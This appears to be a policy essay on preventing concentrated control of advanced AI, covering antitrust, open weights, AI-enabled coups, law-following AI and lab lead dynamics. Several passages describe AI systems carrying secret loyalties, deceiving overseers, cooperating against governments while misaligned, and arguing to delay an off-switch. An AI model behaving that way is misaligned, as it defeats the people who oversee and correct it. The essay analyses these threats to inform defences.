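A court has a better chance of enforcing the law against an AI company if other companies have AI that is about as good. Some people therefore want to keep advanced AI spread among many developers and users, so that nobody gets far enough ahead to ignore everyone else. Chesterman (2026) observes in *Architecture Without an Architect?* that a small number of private companies now make many of the decisions about what frontier AI to build, how quickly and with what safeguards.

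Cotra argues that one company with a large lead could be dangerous even if its AI is perfectly obedient. People will increasingly need AI to protect them from AI, for example to fix software vulnerabilities before attackers find them. If one company's systems were far better than all others, the police and the army would have to rely on its AI to defend against the company itself. With several suppliers, they could use one company's AI to examine another's. Customers who disliked a supplier's terms could leave, and anyone planning a coup would have to win over or defeat several organisations.

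Spreading AI across many developers can also limit the damage from a bad system. Suppose five developers each have a 10% chance of building AI with a dangerous hidden flaw, and the flaws are independent. There is a 0.001% chance that all five do, but a 41% chance that at least one does. Five developers are therefore safer than one only if the others can contain a system that goes wrong. The flaws may also not be independent. Cotra expects developers to train their systems in broadly similar ways, and warns that misaligned AI running the American and Chinese militaries might cooperate against both governments.

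### Buterin's case for defensive technology

Vitalik Buterin, a co-founder of the cryptocurrency network Ethereum, argued for spreading power in his 2023 essay *My techno-optimism*. He complained that both AI enthusiasts and people who fear AI had too many plans for "giving a small group of people extreme and opaque power" (quoted in Unchained). His alternative is "d/acc", or defensive acceleration. The "d" also stands for decentralised, democratic and differential. "Differential" means that some technologies should advance faster than others.

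Buterin thinks people are freer where defence is easier than attack. In an interview with 80,000 Hours, he contrasted island powers, which are more likely to value freedom, democracy and trade, with the Mongolian steppe, where people had to conquer or be conquered. People who can defend themselves easily need a powerful protector less, and an aggressor gains less from being ahead. Buterin would therefore speed up technologies such as secure software and vaccines, and be more careful with those that mainly help attackers.

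One objection to Buterin's argument is that his examples of successful defence, such as reducing smog and repairing the ozone layer, came years after the problems appeared. With superintelligence, people might not get a second attempt. *A Year in Review of Decentralized Accelerationism and Artificial Intelligence* (Buterin, 2025) suggests an emergency measure in case legal liability proves too weak. Large-scale AI hardware would need weekly approval from several international bodies to keep running. By withholding approval, these bodies could cut the world's available computing power by 90–99% for a year or two. The approval would cover every machine or none, so no country could switch off its rivals' chips and keep its own running.

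### Legal tools against monopoly

*An Antimonopoly Approach to Governing Artificial Intelligence* (Narechania and Sitaraman, 2024) divides the industry into four layers: chips, cloud computing, models and applications. A few companies dominate the lower layers, and some of them compete with their own customers higher up. In 2025, for example, Anthropic cut off the coding company Windsurf after reports that OpenAI might buy it, according to Brookings' *To unleash AI innovation, stop model providers from picking the winners*. *AI Neutrality* (2026) points out that a supplier could instead slow down a competitor's service, which is harder to detect.

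Antitrust law mostly deals with abuses after they happen, and cases can take years. Narechania and Sitaraman would rather set rules in advance, as legislatures have long done for railways and utilities.

| Tool | Earlier use | Possible use in AI |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Structural separation | A 1906 law stopped American railways from carrying most goods made by companies they part-owned | Cloud companies could not also sell models or applications |
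| Equal treatment | Utilities published their prices and charged similar customers the same | Chip, cloud and model companies would serve competitors on the same terms as their own divisions |
| Price regulation | Regulators set utility prices that allowed a reasonable return | A regulator would limit what companies charge for computing or model access |
| Interoperability | Phone companies let customers keep their numbers when they switched | A common interface would let an application switch easily between models |
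| Cooperative ownership | Early canals and turnpikes gave their customers much of the voting power | Universities, nonprofits and government would jointly own a research cloud |

Separation is the easiest to enforce, because a regulator only has to check whether a company is in the forbidden business. To enforce equal treatment, a regulator has to examine prices and service, or wait for complaints from businesses that may be afraid to anger their supplier. But separation could reduce competition among frontier developers. Google's own chips and cloud help it keep up with OpenAI and Anthropic, so splitting the company might leave one fewer serious competitor.

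### Investigations and laws in 2025 and 2026

Staff at the Federal Trade Commission (FTC) warned in a January 2025 report that partnerships between large cloud companies and AI developers could make it harder for developers to switch providers and for competitors to get computing power. That September, a federal judge who had ruled that Google illegally monopolised online search barred it from making exclusive deals to distribute its Gemini chatbot. The judge also ordered Google to share some search data with competitors.

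The largest current case concerns Nvidia's agreement to buy Hugging Face, the main website for sharing open models, for $12.93 billion. *AI Antitrust* (Bologa, 2026) reports that the Justice Department is asking whether the purchase would give Nvidia control over how developers distribute AI. *报道：美国司法部质询英伟达收购Hugging Face一事* (鲍), citing Reuters, reports that officials are also looking into whether Nvidia offered customers more chips if they also bought its networking equipment. Nvidia promises that the site will keep supporting other companies' chips, and expects to complete the purchase in the first half of 2027.

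European regulators are examining the same deal, but their power to block it is uncertain. The EU normally reviews a merger only if at least two of the companies each have more than €250 million in EU sales, and Hugging Face's worldwide revenue is about $150 million. Nvidia has challenged the EU's earlier review of its purchase of Run:ai, a small company, and a European court is due to rule on December 16. Turkey's competition authority has opened a formal investigation into Google's AI features, according to Antitrust Intelligence's *Turkish Regulatory Pressure Mounts Over Google’s AI Features* (2026).

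Legislatures have done less. California passed a law in 2025 that set up a group to plan a public computing cluster, CalCompute.

None of this would stop a developer from pulling ahead on its own. American antitrust law forbids unfair ways of gaining or keeping a monopoly, but a company may legally win one by building a better product. A company whose AI greatly sped up its research could leave every competitor behind without breaking this law.

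### Publicly owned compute and models

The main obstacle for new competitors is a lack of money. Bologa points out that building data centres and making advanced AI chips takes enormous sums, and Amazon alone plans roughly $200 billion of capital spending in 2026. Good ideas don't make up for a lack of money. Bornstein (2026) notes that when academics publish a better method, the leading companies adopt it at a larger scale.

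Governments could build data centres and rent them out cheaply, or train models that anyone could use. Narechania and Sitaraman call this a public option, because it would exist alongside private services and discourage overcharging. Their main American example is the National AI Research Resource, a plan to give researchers computing power and data. They warn that if the government merely rented capacity from the big cloud companies, it would strengthen the companies it meant to compete with.

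Existing plans are tiny by industry standards. In 2023, the task force that designed the American resource estimated its cost at $2.6 billion over six years, or about $433 million a year. Amazon plans to spend more than that per day, on average, in 2026. Public money can still produce useful models. In 2025, two Swiss universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus, along with its training data and code, though it was well behind the best commercial models.

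A government could spend enough to train a frontier model, but it would then control a very powerful system. To avoid this, it could give control to an independent body, such as the cooperative that Narechania and Sitaraman suggest for research computing. Universities that depend on public funding might find it hard to resist a determined president, so the cooperative would need secure funding and members in several countries.

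### Open-weight release

An open-weight model is one whose trained parameters anyone can download and run. Once users have their own copy, nobody can cut off their access, raise the price or change the model without their knowledge. Outside researchers can also study the model's inner workings and look for secret loyalties. Open release is therefore especially valuable to countries with no frontier developer of their own.

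Governments could protect companies' right to release models, pay them to do it, or require it after a delay. As a compromise, *Position* (2025) proposes requiring developers to release small "analog" models trained similarly to their largest ones. Researchers could use these to study safety problems that also occur in the larger models. This would spread knowledge more than power, because the public would still lack access to the strongest AI.

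Narechania and Sitaraman doubt that open models alone can do much to counter monopoly. Users still need chips and cloud services, which a few companies control, and some licences forbid using a model to compete with its developer. Google gives away its Android operating system, yet Google and Apple still dominate mobile phones. The best open models are also some months behind the best closed ones.

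The most serious objection to open release is that nobody can undo it. A company can fix a model on its own servers or block a dangerous customer, but it can't recall downloaded copies. Attackers can also retrain their copies to remove safeguards. Defenders of open release reply that security engineers can use the same models to find and fix weaknesses, and that secrecy offers limited protection when spies can steal model weights.

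Delaying a model's release would help where defenders can act quickly. If software companies had a new model for six months before its release, they could use it to find weaknesses in their software and fix many of them. Six months would help much less against a new biological weapon if vaccines and protective equipment took years to produce. The case for open release is therefore much weaker for models that could help people build such weapons.

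### A duty to sell internal models

A company could keep its best model to itself and use it to build better models, or weapons. To prevent this, Cotra suggests a law requiring AI companies to sell outsiders any model they use internally. Someone outside the company would have to check that it complied.

An inspector would first need a complete list of the models running on the company's chips, including any that engineers update every day without renaming. The law would also have to define "use". If a single safety test counted as use, the company would have to sell a model before finding out whether it was dangerous. If testing didn't count, the company could describe months of AI research as testing.

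Even a company that put every model on sale could make the offer nearly worthless. The table lists some ways to do this and rules that might prevent them. Most of the ways appear in *Model access for third-parties* or *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?*.

| Way of complying in name only | Effect on customers | Possible rule |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Delay | They get the model months after employees do | Sales must start within a set number of days of first internal use |
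| A weaker version | The model does worse on difficult tasks | An inspector runs the same tests on both versions |
| A very high price | They can afford very little use | A regulator limits the price to the cost plus a reasonable return |
| Speed or usage limits | Large projects take too long | The company reserves part of its computing capacity for customers |
| Excessive safeguards | The model refuses legitimate work | Vetted customers get a version with fewer restrictions |
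| No further training | They can't adapt the model to their own work | Customers can use the same training tools as employees |

Requiring the same price for everyone wouldn't be enough. Suppose a task costs $1 in computing and the company charges everyone $100, including its own research division. A university with $1 million could buy 10,000 tasks instead of a million. The research division would pay the same price, but the company would keep the $99 profit on each task.

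Delays in outsiders' access would matter more as AI progress sped up. *Model access for third-parties* illustrates this with an AI Futures Project model. Early on, a company's newest AI makes its software research 2.8 times as fast, while outsiders three months behind work about 2 times as fast. Later the figures are 84 and 9, and later still 1,700 and 84. The real gap would probably be smaller, because many outsiders do work that AI speeds up less.

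*Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* proposes a narrower duty to share internal models with researchers at competing companies. If Anthropic built the best AI programmer, Google DeepMind could use it too, and might combine it with better scientific data to produce a stronger model for science. Each company would then gain less from being first to automate AI research. But sharing would help slower companies catch up, which would probably speed up overall progress in the short term.

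Selling everyone access to the strongest systems would conflict with a policy of keeping one country ahead, because foreign developers could train their own models on the systems' answers. Excluding those developers would protect the lead but leave much of the world dependent on whatever the leading country chose to sell.

Equal access to a model also doesn't mean equal use of it. A company with a million chips could run about a thousand times as many copies as a customer who rented a thousand. Public data centres and reserved capacity would narrow this gap but not close it. Defenders of wide access can answer that outsiders don't need to match the company to check it, since looking for a secret loyalty or fixing a hospital's software takes far less computing power than building the next frontier model. This answer is good for audits and basic security but weak for war or business, where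 whoever runs more copies may win.

### Less time for safety work

A developer with a large lead can stop to fix a dangerous model, but one that is two weeks ahead may lose its lead by stopping. Cotra accepts that keeping several companies level would leave less time for safety, and adds that it would be hard to arrange. Thomas (2026), in *AI Companies Can't Regulate Themselves. They Should Regulate Each Other*, blames competition for Anthropic's decision to drop an important safety commitment. The company said it made little sense to keep the commitment alone while competitors raced ahead.

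Supporters of competition can reply that a monopolist might use the extra time to gain power instead of making its AI safer. Competitors can also find problems that a developer misses. *Could internal model transparency tame the AI race?* cites an incident at Hugging Face involving a model that OpenAI used only for internal research. If safety teams at other companies had been able to test the model, they might have found the problem earlier.

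Governments could also make every company follow the same safety rules, so that none fell behind by being careful. Competition law makes it risky for companies to agree on such rules themselves. According to Law360's *Trump Admin Calls AI Giants' Exemption Bid 'Moat-Digging'*, AI companies have asked Congress and federal regulators for a broad exemption that would let them slow down together. The administration's suspicion of this request is reasonable, because companies that can agree to delay their models could also agree to keep prices high or newcomers out. A narrower exemption could let them share safety research and agree on waiting periods under a regulator's supervision, while still barring them from discussing prices or customers. With more companies at the frontier, the regulator would have more to watch, and any one that ignored the waiting period could put pressure on the others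 to ignore it too.

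## Rules and checks on whoever controls the systems

Regulators with the power to stop AI companies need someone who can stop them, as do joint projects, national programmes and private companies, because any of them could use superintelligence to take power. Some researchers therefore care less about who builds it than about the limits on the builder. Well-made rules also bind successors, which matters if a board fires a careful chief executive or voters elect a reckless president.

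Davidson and colleagues develop this view in most detail in *AI-Enabled Coups*. Their analysis covers both single and multiple developers, and both dictatorships and democracies, but they designed the remedies for democracies. They argue that even powerful people have a reason to accept limits now, because nobody yet knows who will be in a position to seize power.

### Open loyalty, secret loyalty and exclusive access

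AI systems could be openly loyal to one leader. Davidson and colleagues imagine a company that replaces its senior engineers with AI trained to follow any legal instruction. Some engineers want it to refuse unethical instructions too, but managers overrule them, arguing that this would slow the work down. Nobody is planning a coup, yet the company ends up with a workforce that will help its leaders do almost anything legal. It is hard to specify when a system should stop obeying leaders, because they have real authority to give orders.

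A secret loyalty is harder to deal with, because someone has to find it first. For now, a person would struggle greatly to put one into a prominent model without colleagues noticing. That protection shrinks as AI takes over the research. Davidson and colleagues don't know whether detection methods will keep up. Even if they do, auditors might have weaker AI than the company they examine, or too little access to use the methods.

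Exclusive access gives a few people far better help than everyone else with hacking, weapons design or political strategy. This is dangerous even if no army or ministry has adopted AI. Exclusive access could result from one developer's lead over the others or from restrictions inside a single company. Many employees can currently use their employer's strongest models. As these models become more dangerous, companies will have good reasons to restrict them, and the chief executive may be the only person able to demand an exemption.

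These risks reinforce one another. For example, a president with a uniquely good AI adviser would be better at persuading an army to buy obedient systems, and a staff of obedient systems would be less likely to report an executive's misconduct.

### Remedies for each risk

Davidson and colleagues want rules on how people may use AI, technical measures to enforce those rules, and other institutions powerful enough to notice and resist violations. The table shows which risks their main remedies address.

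| Risk | Remedies | Main weakness |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Systems loyal only to a leader | Published rules on what systems must refuse, and command divided among several people | The rules may be vague, and leaders can demand exceptions in a crisis |
| Secret loyalties | Independent audits, logs of how staff use AI, and military systems from several suppliers | Auditors may lack access or good enough tools |
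| Exclusive access | Access for several institutions, and disclosure of what the systems can do and who is using them | Dangerous capabilities may reach criminals or hostile states |

Developers already write documents that describe how their models should behave, and train the models to follow them. Davidson and colleagues would add rules against helping with a coup, getting around a company's security or inserting a secret loyalty into a model. Secret loyalties need their own rule because inserting one may not be illegal. They would then have several independent groups test whether the models follow the rules.

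AI systems that refuse to help with a coup won't prevent every attempt, because much of the preparation can consist of legal activities such as lobbying. The plan may become apparent only when hundreds of conversations are reviewed together. Companies would therefore log how people use their most capable systems, and reviewers would check whether each person's use fits their job.

An audit for secret loyalties would need access to the model's inner workings and training data, and preferably to the training code with its full history. Developers could also take a digital fingerprint of a model straight after training and store copies in several safe places. If the fingerprint later changed, auditors would know someone had altered the model. But a matching fingerprint can't rule out a loyalty instilled during training, so the model would still need an audit.

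How widely an AI capability should be shared depends on the capability. Davidson and colleagues would make strategic advice from AI available to the public where possible, so that an opposition party had as good an adviser as the president. They would give hacking tools first to the people who secure critical systems. They would keep military capabilities restricted and have several government bodies supervise them. Where companies withheld a capability from trusted outsiders, those outsiders could at least read the logs of its use.

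Buying military systems from several suppliers helps only if those suppliers use AI from different developers to design and run the systems. If five manufacturers supplied an army's robots but all relied on the same model, the army would still depend on one developer.

These checks take time and money, which gives a leader who dislikes them an excuse to remove them. Davidson and colleagues accept that a determined leader might get rid of many of the checks, but they still expect them to prevent a lot of coups, because many people would consider seizing power only if an easy opportunity came up.

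### An order to surround a legislature

Suppose a legislature is about to vote on removing a president. The president orders the army's autonomous units to surround the building and keep the members out, claiming the vote is part of an illegal plot. Davidson and colleagues propose checks that could stop this order, but someone could disable each of them.

| Check | How it should work here | Who could disable it |
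| --- | --- | --- |
| Rules in the units' AI | The units refuse an unlawful order | Anyone who can retrain or replace the model |
| Divided command | Several officers must approve the order, and some refuse | The president, by replacing officers until enough agree |
| Court veto | A judge blocks the order before the units move | The president, if the units can move without the court |
| Several suppliers | One supplier's compromised units cannot overpower the rest | The defence ministry, by relying on one developer's AI |
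| Alerts to outsiders | Legislators and judges learn of the order in time to respond | Whoever controls the communications network |
| Off-switch | Someone outside the president's control shuts the units down | Whoever can pressure or replace that person |

The units' refusal should stop the order first, since it takes no time and doesn't require an officer to risk a career. But the rule they follow has to be worded carefully, because one that only forbade them to fire on citizens would still let them block the doors. Davidson and colleagues tentatively suggest a broader rule, under which autonomous weapons could operate at home only against foreign invaders or AI systems, and human soldiers would handle any human insurrection. An army would then have to keep enough human soldiers to put down an insurrection, and those soldiers could also refuse orders.

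The most important question is who can change the model. *Advice and Consent for Major Governmental AI Deployments*, from the research organisation Institute for Law & AI, describes one answer. Congress would ban AI by default in certain sensitive government uses. To get an exception, the president would have to submit a detailed plan, including the guardrails, authorised users and permitted modifications, and Congress would vote on it as ordinary legislation. A president who wanted to stop AI units from refusing orders to surround Congress would then need Congress's consent to modify them.

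Congress would first have to pass the ban, over a veto if the president objected. A president might also ignore the ban and order engineers to change the model. To guard against this, the units could reject any update that a court or another body outside the executive had not approved. Davidson and colleagues also want an off-switch that doesn't rely on the AI's judgement, so it would work even if someone had corrupted the model.

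Suppliers can also write limits into their contracts that a government can't change by itself. The Pentagon tested this check in a dispute with Anthropic over the use of AI for surveillance and autonomous weapons. CFR's *The AI Balance of Power* describes how the Pentagon designated the company a supply-chain risk, apparently to punish it and intimidate others. In August 2026 a federal judge in California ruled against the Pentagon. *The Pentagon can stop buying Claude* (Popular AI, 2026) explains that under this ruling the Pentagon may reject a supplier's terms and buy elsewhere, but may not forbid its contractors from doing unrelated business with that supplier. A month later an appeals court in Washington upheld the designation, with one judge dissenting (Stanciuc, 2026, *Appeals court upholds Pentagon supply chain risk label on Anthropic*).

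Even under the California ruling, a government can stop buying from a supplier that insists on limits, and this is easier if it has several others. Buying from many companies therefore protects an army against one company's secret loyalty but weakens each company's terms of service. Limits on military AI would be more secure in a law that applied to every supplier.

### AI that follows the law

O'Keefe, Ramakrishnan and colleagues (2025), in *Law-Following AI*, propose that AI agents in sensitive roles should be loyal to the people they work for, but only within the law. The law would place duties directly on the agents, and developers would have to design them to refuse illegal orders. Current models can read statutes and court decisions directly, so a future agent could look up the relevant law, notice when it changed and consult a lawyer in difficult cases. Earlier writers mostly imagined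 engineers translating a few rules into code.

The alternative is what O'Keefe and colleagues call an "AI henchman", which obeys the law only if breaking it would get its boss into trouble. Human officials have to worry about being prosecuted or sued themselves. To show what could go wrong without that worry, O'Keefe and colleagues describe a prisoner who needs daily medicine to keep their sight. A warden forges a doctor's note to stop the medicine as a punishment, and the prisoner's eyesight is permanently damaged. The prisoner can sue the warden, but the state will probably pay the damages.

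Suppose an AI warden does the same thing in a state that is immune from lawsuits. The AI is not a "person" under the federal civil rights statute, and the medical staff aren't liable because the AI deceived them, so the prisoner has nobody to sue. Legislators could close this gap by letting prisoners sue the state, but compensation wouldn't restore the prisoner's sight. O'Keefe and colleagues would instead bar AI from such jobs unless it had demonstrably learned to follow the law.

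Cotra suggests a similar requirement for companies, which would have to train their models to obey the law instead of the company, and set up internal controls that made it difficult for the chief executive, or anyone else, to secretly train them otherwise. A third party would check that they had complied. Kolt and Caputo (2026) say it is still an open question which laws a particular system should follow, and how to test whether it follows them in realistic settings.

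### Contested, emergency and unjust laws

In the example of the surrounded legislature, the president's lawyers say the vote is illegal, the legislature's lawyers disagree, and no court has ruled. If the units defer to the president's lawyers, the law doesn't restrain the president. If they interpret the constitution for themselves, machines decide who governs. Waiting for a court to rule before taking any drastic action would usually be safer, but if an armed crowd were attacking the legislature, doing nothing would help the crowd. The rules would have to state in advance who settles such a dispute and what the units may do in the meantime. Davidson and colleagues also warn that leaders could use AI to write very persuasive legal justifications for a coup.

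Emergency powers could make the president's order legal. Leaders tend to use these powers during wars and disasters, when other institutions have the least time to examine what a leader is doing. A constitution could exempt the legislature and the courts from all emergency orders, and make emergency authority over autonomous forces expire within days unless legislators renewed it. A president who kept legislators from meeting would then lose that authority automatically.

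Unjust laws are the hardest case, because obeying them is part of the problem. In the United States of the 1850s, a law-following machine might have sent people who had escaped slavery back to their owners. In 1933 the German parliament passed the Enabling Act, which let Hitler's government make laws without parliament. After that, a law-following army would have offered little protection. But O'Keefe and colleagues ask systems to refuse illegal orders, which doesn't require the systems to carry out every legal one. Developers could add further refusals, such as never helping to cancel an election.

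However, the more a system refuses on moral grounds, the more political power its developer gains, because the developer chooses the morals. O'Keefe and colleagues consider the law a more legitimate guide than a set of values for similar reasons. A short public list of extra prohibitions, which a legislature could change only by a large majority, would be a reasonable compromise. A dictator with that majority could still change the list, as he could most constitutions.

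### The White House accord

In the United States, the main agreement on checks inside AI companies is voluntary. President Trump and the heads of six companies signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence on September 29, 2026. The companies are Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and Elon Musk's SpaceX, which signed as xAI. Mascellino (2026), in *Trump, Six AI Giants Sign 'Super Intelligence' Safety Accord*, describes its four layers of control:

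- Internal controls monitor each model's capabilities and alignment during training and use, including risks from hacking and from biological and chemical threats.
- An internal team checks that the controls work and that the company fixes any problems.
- An independent external auditor or evaluator also assesses the controls.
- An independent committee of the board receives reports from all of them and oversees the repairs.

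The accord had no deadlines until the companies met the administration's AI task force on December 3. They agreed that by December 31 they would form the internal teams, hire external auditors and announce plans for technical safety controls. Minimum internal standards should follow by January 31, 2027, and each company will "aim" to hold a meeting of its board committee by the same date. Stan (2026), in *White House says AI labs will hire auditors to ‘monitor model safety’*, points out that the auditors have no deadline for finishing their work. A company that misses a deadline faces no penalty, according to Faisal (2026) in *Trump's AI Task Force Gives Six Tech Giants Until Dec 31*.

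External auditors could become a useful check if companies gave them enough access to look for secret loyalties. But all four of the accord's layers report to the company. The accord doesn't give Congress or the courts access to the audits, provide for sharing the strongest systems with anyone, or restrict what a government may do with AI. A chief executive who controlled the board could weaken every layer. The accord therefore deals mainly with accidents and misuse by outsiders, and only partly with misuse by the people in charge.

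Amodei, whose own plan would make outside testing compulsory, called the accord only "a start", while Sacks praised the companies for "accepting responsibility" (Basu, 2026, *Trump's AI "constitution" crowns day of accelerating ambition*). The accord's text mentions possible later laws. An executive order from June is also voluntary. It invites companies to give security agencies early access to their models but gives the government no power to block a release (Tech Times, 2026, *Trump AI Order Creates Voluntary 30-Day Review Window for Frontier Models*).

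### Binding law in Europe, California and New York

The European Union, California and New York have passed AI laws that carry penalties. The EU's AI Act covers all general-purpose models but puts extra duties on the most powerful ones, which it presumes include any model trained with more than 10²⁵ FLOP. The main duties in the two state laws apply to companies with more than $500 million in yearly revenue that train models with more than 10²⁶ FLOP.

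| Law | Status in December 2026 | Main duties for the largest developers | Maximum fine |
| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| EU AI Act | Duties since August 2025, and fines possible since August 2026 | Assess and reduce serious risks, protect models from theft and report serious incidents | 3% of worldwide yearly revenue or €15 million, whichever is higher |
| California's Transparency in Frontier Artificial Intelligence Act | In force since January 2026 | Publish a safety framework, report critical incidents, normally within 15 days, and protect whistleblowers | $1 million per violation |
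| New York's RAISE Act | Takes effect on January 1, 2027 | Publish a safety framework and report incidents within 72 hours | $1 million, then $3 million for repeated violations |

The EU could fine a company with $50 billion in yearly revenue up to $1.5 billion, 1,500 times California's maximum for one violation. California's law may still protect better against a chief executive in one respect, because it requires companies to assess catastrophic risks from models they use only internally and to send summaries to the state. Its whistleblower protections can also help the state learn about internal use, at least while companies still employ people who could report it.

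The EU requires companies to report serious AI incidents but defines them by the harm they cause, so a company might decide that a near miss doesn't count. LawAI's *The EU AI Act Mandates AI Incident Reporting* discusses an incident involving OpenAI and Hugging Face, and urges regulators to interpret the duty according to its purpose so that similar incidents don't go unreported. Mackenzie Arnold of LawAI wants American law to require incident reports and let officials investigate serious cases, because voluntary reporting has proved insufficient.

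None of these laws expressly requires an audit for secret loyalties, and they barely apply to a head of state. The EU's act exempts systems used only for military, defence or national security purposes. California's definition of catastrophic risk excludes lawful activity by the federal government. The order to surround a legislature would probably fall outside all of these laws, unless the company had breached one of its duties in training the system.

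Congress could also override the state laws. Many Republicans want it to, but LawAI's *AI Preemption and “Generally Applicable” Laws*, written before the 2026 midterm elections, calculated that an ordinary bill would need seven Democratic votes in the Senate. It predicted that supporters would have to offer some substantive federal regulation in exchange, and that most likely nothing would pass.

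### Overseeing systems that people can't understand

Even a well-enforced law is of little use if the people enforcing it can't tell what the AI is doing. Rost (2026) argues in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance* that theories of government assume that those who govern and those they govern have roughly similar minds. Citizens have to be able to follow a government's reasons, recognise its abuses and judge its record. Rost finds that a superintelligence with limited authority over people would fail four of six tests of good government.

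Better institutions might solve two of these failures, by keeping the AI's authority narrow and making the system resilient. The other two are more fundamental. People couldn't understand the AI's reasons, and they would always be too far behind it to contest its decisions effectively. Rost's argument is about AI that governs people, but a judge or an auditor trying to supervise AI that works for a president would face much the same problem.

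Rost also expects checks that normally back each other up to weaken together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the AI. In the legislature example, the officers, the judge and the legislators might all rely on the same AI system for information about what the units were doing. If that information were misleading, divided command, the court veto and the alerts would fail at once.

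The usual reply is that overseers can use AI as well. O'Keefe and colleagues cite proposals for trusted systems to monitor more capable or less trusted ones as a reason not to ban AI from government altogether. Rose Hadshar, who co-wrote *AI-Enabled Coups*, told Qureshi of 80,000 Hours that she wants several branches of government to have the best systems, along with AI tools that help people make sense of the world. Courts and legislatures could choose models from different developers, so that one corrupted system couldn't deceive all of them.

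This reply works best when several developers have similarly capable systems. If one company were far ahead, overseers with a weaker system could still check some of its AI's work, since finding a mistake in a proof is often easier than writing the proof. But they might miss a clever deception.

Some checks need much less understanding. A clerk can compare two fingerprints or count the officers who have approved an order, and a guard can turn off the power. Rost argues that people must be able to override an AI without needing abilities they lack. A simple off-switch meets that condition, but its holder would still have to decide when to use it, and the president's AI might be very good at arguing for delay.

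## Would one developer pull far ahead of the rest?

Much of the disagreement about policy comes from different expectations about how far ahead the leading developer will get. If rivals stay close, they can check each other, but if one developer pulls far ahead, it becomes urgent to settle who controls it.

### How a lead in months becomes a lead in capability

Cotra argues that even a constant gap of a few months between the leading companies could become very dangerous. If the leader is three months ahead, the follower is now where the leader was three months ago. The faster the leader has progressed since then, the larger its advantage in capability.

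If AI made developers' research ten times faster, a three-month lead would equal thirty months of progress at the earlier speed. That is roughly the gap between the first version of ChatGPT, in November 2022, and the best models of May 2025.

This calculation assumes that the follower takes the same path as the leader, three months later, and copies nothing. The table shows the results under other assumptions. In every row, the leader starts ahead by three months of work at ordinary speed. Unless the table gives another speed, the leader immediately begins working ten times as fast, and the follower does the same once it reaches the leader's starting point.

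| Situation | Gap after 3 months, in ordinary months | Gap after 6 months |
| --- | --- | --- |
| The follower takes the same path | 30 | 30 |
| The follower has too few chips and only ever works five times as fast | 30 | 45 |
| The follower rents the leader's AI and works five times as fast from the start | 6 | 6 |
| The follower learns everything the leader knows, one month late | 10 | 10 |
| Both are short of chips and only double their speed | 6 | 6 |

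A follower that speeds up later stops the gap from growing but does not close it. If the leader stopped work, that follower could still catch up in three months, whereas one stuck at normal speed would need thirty. In a real intelligence explosion, the leader would probably keep accelerating. If it worked at twenty times normal speed for the next three months, a follower on the same path would end up sixty months of normal-speed work behind.

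Copying helps the follower most. Requiring the leader to sell its internal models would have much the same effect as the scenario in the table where the follower rents the leader's AI, and spies could have a similar effect by stealing the leader's methods. A shortage of chips can either hold back the leader or leave a poorer rival further behind.

### How close the developers are now

The leading closed models, which people can use only through their developers, were very close in capability in the spring of 2026. On a scale from the research organisation Epoch AI that combines many benchmarks into one score, OpenAI's GPT-5.5 Pro scored 159, Google's Gemini 3.1 Pro 157 and Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7 156. The margins of error are larger than these differences, so the order is uncertain. OpenAI's main models had taken more than eight months to gain eight points, which suggests that a three-point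 lead amounts to a few months at most.

Open-weight models are somewhat further behind. *How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures an open model's lag as the number of days since a publicly available closed model first reached the same score. On December 3, the best open model, the Chinese Kimi K3.1 Pro, was 93 days behind, and the best American one, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. Kimi had been 64 days behind when its weights came out on November 4, because the best open model's lag grows by a day every day until someone releases a better one.

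The gap is wider for some of the skills that matter most in a struggle for power. In October 2026, Epoch AI found that the best open model was six to seven months behind the frontier on tests of hacking and computer security (Barry, *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber*). The UK government's AI Security Institute found a gap of four to seven months for slightly older models, down from six to ten months through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

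The measured gap also depends on the test. *How far behind are open models?* compares results on 17 benchmarks and finds that open models trail by roughly four to six months when the questions are public, but eight to ten when they are private. Developers may have prepared their models for the public questions, deliberately or not, so Raschka's estimate of three months could be too low.

The number of months by which open-weight models lag closed models has changed little, even though the frontier has probably moved faster. Epoch AI's *Open-weight models* lists an average lag of about three months in October 2025 and four in May 2026, and Raschka, using a different index, gets three in December. If closed models now improve twice as fast as before, a 93-day lag equals about six months of progress at the old rate. This would be a mild case of the effect Cotra describes.

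All these comparisons use released models, and Raschka warns that companies may have reached the same scores earlier in private. A company that wanted to use its lead to gain power would have good reason to keep its best model to itself. Public rankings would then show a close race even if one developer had pulled far ahead.

### Evidence that AI speeds up AI research

METR's study of Anthropic is the best evidence on what happens inside a company. The study used Anthropic's version of Epoch AI's score, which also covers unreleased models. According to Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026), the score has risen 1.9 times as fast since October 2025 as in the previous year and a half, with a 95% confidence interval of 1.5 to 2.8. METR is confident that faster growth in training compute doesn't explain the speedup. Mowshowitz points out in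 *AI R&D Is Accelerating Towards Potential RSI in 2027* (2026) that someone who looked only at public models could still argue that the pace had not changed, apart from one jump.

Faster progress doesn't prove that AI is causing it. Epoch AI earlier found acceleration on three of four measures and attributed it to reasoning models, which work through a problem step by step before answering. People invented that technique, and a single good idea can speed up progress for a while without starting a feedback loop. METR thinks other causes contributed in late 2025, before AI became the main cause.

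Employees' own estimates of how much AI speeds up their work are weak evidence. Anthropic's staff informally report that its internal models make them about 12 times as productive. But in a METR trial in early 2025, software developers took 19% longer with AI tools while believing that the tools made them faster. METR (2026) also concluded in May that one of Anthropic's staff surveys provided little evidence about risk, partly because of its small sample and how it framed the questions.

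Cotra's estimate of a tenfold speed-up comes from a calculation rather than from what employees say. To double the overall pace of progress with the same growth in compute, algorithms would have to improve perhaps two to three times as fast. Finding better algorithms takes both researchers' work and chips for experiments. If the two matter equally, researchers would have to work four to nine times as fast, which is the square of the improvement in algorithms. Easy ideas would also run out sooner, which raises the estimate further, though the true number could be much higher or lower.

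By the same reasoning, a company with plenty of chips has some protection against a rival with better AI. In Cotra's simple model, having four times as many chips for experiments helps as much as having researchers who work four times as fast. A leader would therefore struggle to pull away from a competitor with far more computing power, at least until the leader's AI needed fewer experiments to find good ideas.

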